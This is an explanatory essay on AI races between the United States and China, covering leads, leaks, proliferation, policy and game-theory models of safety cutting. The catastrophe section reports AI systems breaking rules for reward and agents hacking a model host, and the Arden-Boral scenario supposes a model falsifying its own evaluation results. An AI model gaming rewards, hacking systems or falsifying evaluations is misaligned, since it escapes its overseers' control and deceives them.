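# Races between national AI projects: haste, leaks and the spread of dangerous capabilities

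## What is a race between national AI projects, and why might it be dangerous?

In a race between national AI projects, two or more states compete to be the first to have the most advanced artificial intelligence, because they expect the winner to gain an advantage that the others cannot later overcome. The United States and China are the main competitors. Each competitor is under pressure to move faster or accept more risk because it expects its rivals to do so. This pressure is usually called race dynamics.

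National leaders have talked about AI as a race for about a decade. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and that year China set a goal of leading by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted more than a dozen governments that had announced national AI initiatives. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

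A national AI project is a state's effort to have the most advanced AI, whether a government runs the work itself or relies on companies that it backs, protects or directs. The word "project" recalls the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb, and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme for AI. But the leading developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, partly because companies got there first. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, a year before the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the commission asked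 for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on semiconductors. A state that does not own the laboratory backs it in roughly these ways, by funding it, buying from it and trying to keep the best chips from the other side.

### The terms of the debate

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model without repeating the training.

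Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same computing power, such as a better network design. They are much easier to carry away than a data centre. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reckoned in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call, and that within a few years an advantage in algorithms might be worth as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

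Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a laboratory experiment. A few writers say AGI already exists. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

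The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI does the research that improves AI. Researchers call the resulting rapid rise in capability an intelligence explosion. If, for illustration, the first major improvement takes twelve months and each improved system halves the time to the next one, then the second takes six months, the third three, and the fourth six weeks, so all four arrive within two years. Nobody knows whether progress would follow such a curve. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues think that the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of such an explosion.

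A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. If one company finishes a model in January and its nearest competitor could match it in July, the lead is six months. A lead of six months counts as narrow, and one of a year or more counts as wide. But the same lead in months can correspond to very different gaps in capability. In the illustration above, a rival six months behind is one improvement short when the leader completes its second, and three short when the leader completes its fourth.

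This is why some people expect even a modest lead to turn into a decisive advantage, one large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Situational Awareness* compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. With a technological lead of twenty to thirty years, the US-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any lead before its holder can use it.

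### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

A race normally has a prize for being first, but an arms race has no finishing line. Each side adds weapons because the other has, and this can continue for decades without a winner. Scholars have tried to distinguish arms races from ordinary military modernisation, and one test is how fast defence spending grows. The historical average is 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, while in an arms race growth exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Paul Scharre applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), and AI did not meet it. But the test measures military budgets, so it would miss a contest that states conduct mainly through private companies and with private money.

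Commercial competition differs from both, because the runner-up can also sell its product. Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, and Bennett School (2026), a public-policy school at Cambridge, groups it with electricity and telecommunications. Countries that adopted electricity late still benefited from it. Fierce competition also doesn't always ruin safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of drug makers, who are under great pressure to reach the market first but rarely compete by skipping safety trials, since regulators would reject the drug and courts would hold the company liable. Companies that develop AI face much weaker checks of this kind, and competing states have no regulator above them.

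The present contest does not fit neatly into any of these categories. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), by the German research group PEASEC, found economic and security interests mixed with a desire for status, and opportunities for cooperation that governments rarely use. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that it is unclear how to measure who is ahead, or how better AI becomes national power.

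The race may also have no prize. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace argues that people can race even when going fast is not clearly in their own interest. She compares them to chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. If the first superintelligence escapes its makers' control, the country that builds it wins nothing. But governments' belief in a prize is still enough to start a race.

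### Four routes to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it threatens about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Race dynamics could lead to either in four ways.

The most direct danger is that a developer cuts safety work to save time and then loses control of its system. Developers train models partly by rewarding them, and the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. A capable system may find an unintended way to earn the reward, or may behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently in use. The alignment problem is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues say that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which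 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A race would leave less time to work on the alignment problem and make it harder for competitors to work on it together.

Governments face the same pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how politicians, particularly in the United States, cite the rivalry as a reason not to regulate AI at home. Lawfare reports that when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that AI be put into a range of military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

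Secrets can also leak to a rival. A leak may not hurt anyone directly, but it does damage by narrowing or erasing a lead. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese spies could easily infiltrate American AI laboratories. He feared that a state that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, overtake the laboratory it had robbed. Some object that stolen methods are of little use without practical experience of running huge training jobs, but Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese developers already had that experience.

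Another danger is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not develop it. This can happen through theft or because a developer publishes its model's weights. In the long run, better algorithms may also let many groups build similar systems on ordinary hardware. *Situational Awareness* gives the example of North Korea, which by US assessments has an offensive bioweapons programme but only a limited ability to genetically engineer organisms. Access to very capable AI systems working as scientists might remove that limit. Haste makes proliferation worse because, as Grey and Segerie point out, powerful capabilities then reach bad actors before adequate security measures are in place. Proliferation also differs in kind from a leak to one rival great power, which is restrained by the threat of retaliation against its cities, because a terrorist group may have nothing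 comparable to lose.

Finally, fear of losing can lead to sabotage or war, even if every AI system works as its makers intended. A government that expects to fall permanently behind might disable its rival's data centres, or launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats this sort of war as a second-order effect, in which the race raises tension between states and almost any event could then set off the fighting. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would attack, since both leading competitors have nuclear weapons and policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think restraint would be less likely if one side could see that the other's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also note that a large share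 of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, over which the two powers might fight anyway. Specialists disagree about when the danger would be greatest, and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes debate over whether it lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the rapid race itself.

### How the dangers feed one another

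In a hypothetical race between two states, Arden and Boral, a company in Arden is eight months ahead and has a model that does most of its AI research. The company plans five months of tests before it lets the model design a successor. Then spies from Boral copy the weights. When Arden discovers the theft, officials tell the company that its lead is gone, and the company cuts the tests to three weeks. The dropped tests would have shown that the model falsifies its own evaluation results, and the successor it designs does the same.

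In Boral, meanwhile, a contractor sells a copy of the stolen weights, and a criminal group uses it to shut down hospitals and power stations in Arden. Arden blames Boral's government. Boral's generals see Arden's data centres drawing more power than ever, conclude that an intelligence explosion has begun, and propose to disable the data centres while they still can. Arden expects this, so it moves the work to secret sites and puts the successor model, which nobody has properly tested, in charge of defending its networks.

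The theft might fail, the company might insist on its tests, or the generals might be overcautious and wait, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one step in it. But the theft alone raises the odds of an untested system, of an attack by criminals and of a war, so estimates of these dangers should not treat them as independent. The remedies interact too. Tighter secrecy makes weights harder to steal but also hinders public debate about the risks, which Rendall and colleagues list among the drawbacks of racing.

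### Where the worry came from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models a race in which teams can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, the danger in the model increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom added that the first project to develop superintelligence might be able to take over the world, and that states that feared this might strike before it could.

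Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, and assess both. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* later argued that the danger of a reckless race is a reason for the United States to win it, because only a healthy lead would give the country room to slow down when safety required it. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

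## Are the United States and China racing, and how close are they?

People who say that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI may mean that leaders on both sides talk about winning, that governments act as though being first matters more than money or caution, or that both countries are trying to build the same thing. American leaders talk about a race, but their policies only partly fit one. Chinese leaders talk about it much less, and their main plans are for using AI across the economy.

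### What American leaders say

The best-known official call for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) proposed a new Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, but added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to a description of superintelligence.

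The commission recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the money. The companies would do the work, whereas the army directed the original Manhattan Project. The commission can only advise Congress, and critics complained that it had little evidence for its case. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's statement that the two countries were "neck and neck". But that statement is about emerging technologies in general, and which country leads depends on the technology, so it isn't an estimate of the gap in AI.

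President Trump's language has hardly changed since he returned to office. In July 2025, he wrote in the foreword to his AI Action Plan that the United States must have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*). On 29 September 2026, he told industry executives, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead" (The Business Times, *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*). On 19 November, he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi Jinping, that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). On 4 December, he said at a chip factory in Arizona that "whoever wins SI wins" (RealClearPolitics,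 *Trump Warns*, 2026).

"SI" here stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would use the term, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later he signed an executive order to make the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of an "era of super intelligence". The order covers letters, announcements and other documents that are not statutes, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). So an American official who now speaks of a superintelligence race may just mean competition in AI, including existing chatbots and chips. Such remarks are poor evidence that Washington is trying to build a system far more capable than people, though they are good evidence that it wants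 to win.

In 2025, many officials doubted that such a system was coming soon. Dean Ball, who helped to write the Action Plan as a White House adviser, told TIME that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion unlikely. The plan didn't mention AGI. The Biden administration had taken the idea more seriously. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, began classified planning for AGI in 2022, and officials played out American and Chinese moves against each other at meetings in the White House Situation Room.

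### What Washington does

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). The force has until the start of February 2027, 120 days after the announcement, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, said, "The risk of not being first is high" (Hindustan Times, *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*). He thinks a country that comes first faces less danger from its adversaries than one that comes second, and can deal with the dangers better. According to the same article, the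 force will leave the management of risk mainly to industry. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government.

A few days earlier, on 29 September, Trump and six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep those models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no limit on the size or speed of training runs. A government willing to accept any risk to win would be unlikely to sign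 such an accord, but a company under pressure could still rush its work after signing.

Spending looks more like a race. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, which TIME estimated was equivalent to a dozen Manhattan Projects a year in today's dollars. Most of this is private money invested for profit, and some of it would be spent even without a Chinese rival. But the government has used the rivalry to justify removing obstacles to this investment. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

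Other American actions don't fit the idea of a race. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China but has repeatedly loosened the rules, and Rendall and colleagues take its permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that it isn't racing consistently. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested on Fox News that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American suppliers, so selling chips could be a way of competing. The mass dismissals of early 2025 are harder to explain as competition. According to Rendall and colleagues, they removed most of the federal employees working on AI because the government's cost-cutters had targeted everyone still on probation.

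American leaders want to win the AI race, and American companies are spending as if they have to. But the country has no single AI programme with one aim, and its cabinet members disagree publicly about how much to sell to China.

### What Beijing wants

China's 2017 plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a competitive goal that a country could achieve without being first to AGI. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 is mostly about use. It calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, which China could achieve with models a year behind the best American ones.

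Xi presents China as the champion of sharing AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Sharing also serves a competitive purpose. The Daily Jagran describes the proposal as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems, and a country can gain a great deal of influence by supplying other countries with AI, even if a rival has a better model.

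China's foreign ministry has also rejected a slowdown in AI development. This is weaker evidence of a race than it looks, because a government that wants AI in every factory and hospital has as much reason to refuse a slowdown as one that wants to reach superintelligence first. The country that is behind would also give up its chance to catch up if it agreed to slow down.

Spending also points towards use. In March 2025 Beijing announced a state-led venture fund that was to raise about a trillion yuan (138 billion dollars) over twenty years, or about 7 billion dollars a year, for AI and several other technologies. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about 53 billion dollars) for AI and cloud computing over three years. The five American companies were spending several times as much. This comparison understates China's effort, because local governments also provide cheap land and power, and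 construction costs less in China than in Virginia.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argued in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models were all civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. He thought American policy rested on a misunderstanding of how closely these companies worked with the military. Some Chinese companies nonetheless aim to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. In both countries, some companies are more openly devoted to AGI than the governments that back them.

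China's treatment of scarce chips is a useful test of whether it is racing the United States to AGI. If its leaders expected AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years, they would probably take every good chip they could get. Instead they have discouraged and delayed purchases of Nvidia's H200, apparently to help Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. This suggests that they expect a long contest, in which dependence on an American supplier would be a serious weakness. It could also mean that they don't see AGI as the end of a race at all.

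### A race that talk could create

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 about the dangers of race talk, has since concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. In earlier arms races, groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats in much the same way.

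Some companies have used the rivalry to ask for favours. After DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told the White House that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and asked it to cut regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Both men may be right about China, but their companies would benefit from what they asked for, so it would be better to have evidence from someone with less to gain.

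The belief that China is racing to build AGI could become true because American officials act on it. They would restrict China's access to chips and tell American companies to speed up. The Chinese government, which may have cared mainly about industrial uses, would see a rival trying to hold it down while pursuing a decisive advantage. It would then spend heavily on AGI and close off its research, and American officials would point to the new programme as proof that they had been right. Triolo thought in 2025 that this self-fulfilling prophecy was already under way. He added that officials in Beijing knew about the American theory of a decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications.

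Someone can accept nearly all of this and still believe the two countries are racing. China's AI companies are building more capable models whatever the government's motive, and a model trained to run factories may also be good at hacking. The government's intentions can also change much faster than data centres can be built. If Beijing decided next year that AGI mattered above all else, it would already have the engineers, companies and power stations. And a government that is behind has good reason to talk about cooperation until it has caught up. On this view, Washington should plan for what China could do, because it can't be sure what Xi intends.

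I find that a good argument for watching China closely, but a weaker one for claiming that it's already racing to superintelligence.

If silence, cooperation and industrial plans all count as signs of a hidden race, then nothing China did could count against one. Better signs would be a merger of the leading laboratories under state control, a sudden end to published research, or an order sending most of the country's best chips to one project. There is no public evidence of any of these in either country. There is plenty of evidence that the two countries are intense rivals and that neither wants to fall behind, which is enough to put pressure on developers.

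### Measuring the gap

Neither Trump nor Lehane put a number on the American lead, which Trump called "very big" and Lehane called narrow. The most direct measure of the lead is time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score and compares the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same level. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

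That average covers only past lags, because nobody can calculate the lag behind today's best model until a Chinese model matches it. If an American company released a record-breaking model in September and no Chinese model had equalled it by December, the lag would be at least three months, but its final length would be unknown. Epoch's figure also predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the gap has grown since.

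The gap looks smaller on other tests. Stanford University's AI Index compared the two countries' best chatbots using votes from people who judged their answers without knowing which model wrote them. The American advantage fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But people asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters a lot in a week-long programming task.

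A company's published models can understate or overstate its abilities. A company may keep its best system for its own research, which would hide part of its lead. A follower may train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and score well without being able to make the next advance itself. The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is also different from China's lag. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of theirs closed, and American companies publish open-weight models too.

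The United States has a much larger advantage in computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent, although the database covered only a small part of the world's total and Chinese owners may be more secretive. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, so a fivefold gap would put China roughly a year behind if nothing else differed. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage by using efficient methods and renting chips abroad.

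More chips also let a country run more copies of its models. Suppose both countries had models that were equally good at AI research, but one could run 500,000 copies and the other 100,000. The models would score the same on tests, yet one country would have five times as many of them doing research. A country that is only slightly behind on benchmarks can therefore be much less powerful, and this difference would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

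More of the top AI researchers studied in China than in the United States, but more of them work in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked in the United States and only 28 percent in China. The share working in the United States had been 59 percent three years earlier. The United States has relied heavily on Chinese graduates choosing to stay, and it could lose part of this advantage through its own visa policy.

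China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds new capacity much faster. For now this helps its AI developers only to a limited extent, because they don't have enough good chips to use the power. American companies have better access to chips but sometimes struggle to power them. If China learns to make good chips in large numbers, its electricity supply could become a decisive advantage.

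These measures cover different periods. Benchmarks show what each side could do when it last released a model, computing power affects what it can do over the next year or two, and energy and talent matter more after that. Together they suggest that the United States is months ahead in published models and further ahead in the means of using them, but that its advantage may not last. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, believes the United States has the advantage but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

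### Who else could matter?

A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but hardly any of them could pay for a frontier model today. Countries other than the United States and China matter more for what they can supply, withhold or steal than as competitors.

Some other countries control parts of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and chemicals, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the processors. Any of these countries could slow one side down by refusing to sell, but they are not entirely free to choose. When the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022, it pulled in Japan and the Netherlands against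 their will, according to The Cairo Review, and both were still objecting to parts of the policy in 2025. Japan and South Korea also train their own models, though neither has kept up with the United States or China.

The French company Mistral is a serious developer but has far less money than its American rivals. Google DeepMind is based in Britain but owned by an American company. European governments have more influence as regulators of a large market, and Britain has helped build a network of public institutes that test advanced models.

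The Gulf states have money, energy and land. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirates need American permission to buy the chips, so Washington can still stop the project from serving a rival. But a host country that rented computing power to Chinese developers could narrow China's gap with the United States without building any notable models itself. In November 2026 American officials, evidently worried about this, began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

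Russia has the weakest AI industry of the major military powers, despite Putin's prediction that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Sanctions restrict its access to chips, and many of its programmers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia is very unlikely to train the most advanced model, but its capable spies and hackers might steal one. It could also use its nuclear arsenal to threaten any country that seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

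## Why would a developer that fears disaster still cut safety?

A developer that takes the danger seriously may still cut safety, because its own caution won't prevent a disaster if a less careful rival finishes first. Researchers have checked this reasoning with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They write down what each competitor wants, knows and can do, and then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no competitor would want to change its own as long as the others keep to theirs, even if the result is very bad for all of them.

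### How much safety can a leader afford?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, every team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

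Suppose that Arden and Boral, the two imaginary states, know each other's capabilities, and that Arden leads by Δ. If Arden chooses a safety of s, Boral can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Boral's AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what overtaking is worth to Boral. If Boral stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, because Arden's AI is safe with probability s. So Boral overtakes if

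s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which is the same as s > Δ/e. Arden therefore cannot afford a safety higher than Δ/e, unless Δ/e is more than 1, in which case it can be totally safe. Armstrong and colleagues arrive at the same rule.

If the enmity is 0.5 and Arden leads by 0.2, Arden can set its safety as high as 0.4 without giving Boral a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Boral would get 0.2 from winning with a safety of 0.2, and it gets the same 0.2 (half of Arden's 0.4) from staying behind. With a lead of only 0.05, Arden can set its safety no higher than 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Starting from the lead of 0.2, either halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise Arden's safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

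If Arden insisted on a safety of 0.5, Boral would overtake it with a safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise from 60 percent to about 70 percent. So even a leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would have a reason not to be more careful.

These numbers are not forecasts. The lead is measured on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 0.2 lets Arden be 0.2 safer than Boral and still tie. Nobody knows how many months that lead would be. The rule also depends on the assumption that the slightest edge decides the race.

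The model has a simple way to represent how much skill matters. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, skipping precautions is the only way to get ahead, and the teams take none at all. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the average chance of disaster for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, their formulas give these results:

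| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Two ignorant teams are safe in the table, but any higher enmity would create some risk. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and teams that know they are nearly level push each other to cut safety. Whether it's worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on the enmity. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer. But if the enmity is 1 and μ is 2, two teams that know everything have a 42 percent chance of disaster, against 33 percent for two teams that know only their own capability.

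Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams rather than splitting them, because this exception is narrow and the members of a divided team would remember what the others could do.

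### Should a state race at all?

All the teams in that model race, whatever the danger. A government might also consider not racing, if its rival would do the same. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to Arden and that mutual waiting is worth 2. If both states race, each has an even chance of the prize. Racing also brings an expected loss, meaning the chance of a disaster multiplied by its cost. Both states suffer this loss, even if only one of them races. Arden's payoffs are then as follows, and Boral's are the same with the roles reversed:

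| | Expected loss of 4 | Expected loss of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both wait | 2 | 2 |
| Arden races, Boral waits | 6 | −90 |
| Both race | 1 | −95 |
| Arden waits, Boral races | −4 | −100 |

When the expected loss is 4, Arden does better by racing, whatever Boral does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if Boral waits, and 1 instead of −4 if Boral races. Boral reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 2 if they both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait won't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

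When the expected loss is 100, Arden prefers to wait if Boral waits (2 instead of −90) but still prefers to race if Boral races (−95 instead of −100). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither side gains by racing while the other waits, so each mainly needs to know that the other is waiting.

The change comes at an expected loss of 8, where racing alone is worth no more than mutual waiting. If the expected loss is below 3, each state would rather both race than both wait, so they face no dilemma.

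Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They say Washington might race if it believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But they argue that the same beliefs imply that a race would be extremely dangerous, so cooperation makes strategic sense.

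Hunter Ash, who calls himself about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, has claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well over 50 percent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, is a reply to him. Suppose winning is worth W, doom is a loss of D, and nothing happens if nobody builds the AI. If the chance of doom is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, which is what Ash worries about most.

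The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the ratio of D to W is a matter of opinion. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might see winning as the difference between death and a nearly endless life. Such a leader could accept a high chance of disaster.

An assurance game also leaves the question of how much assurance each side needs. In the example above, let p be the chance, in Arden's estimation, that Boral will wait, and L the expected loss. Arden does better by waiting if

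p(L − 8) > 5(1 − p)

With an expected loss of 9, Arden needs to be more than 83 percent sure that Boral will wait before it waits too. With an expected loss of 100, about 5 percent is enough, because the best result is so much better than all the others. A state therefore needs less trust in its rival to wait when the disaster would be worse.

But this holds only if both sides believe in the danger. If Boral thinks the expected loss is 4, it will race no matter what Arden does. Arden knows this, so it will race too, even if it's sure the true figure is 100.

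### RAND's model: a slower pace rather than a halt

Governments are unlikely to stop AI development completely, so the more realistic choice may be between a careful pace and a reckless one. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models this choice. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c.

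A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, where x is the careful country's chance. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average but bears the shared loss c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and x is 0.2. The gain is then 3, so a shared loss of 2 leads both countries to accelerate, while a loss of 4 makes mutual restraint stable. If the runner-up could get 6 by adopting the winner's technology, the gain would fall to 1.2. A careful country gives up less here than in a game where waiting means conceding the race, because it still has some chance of winning.

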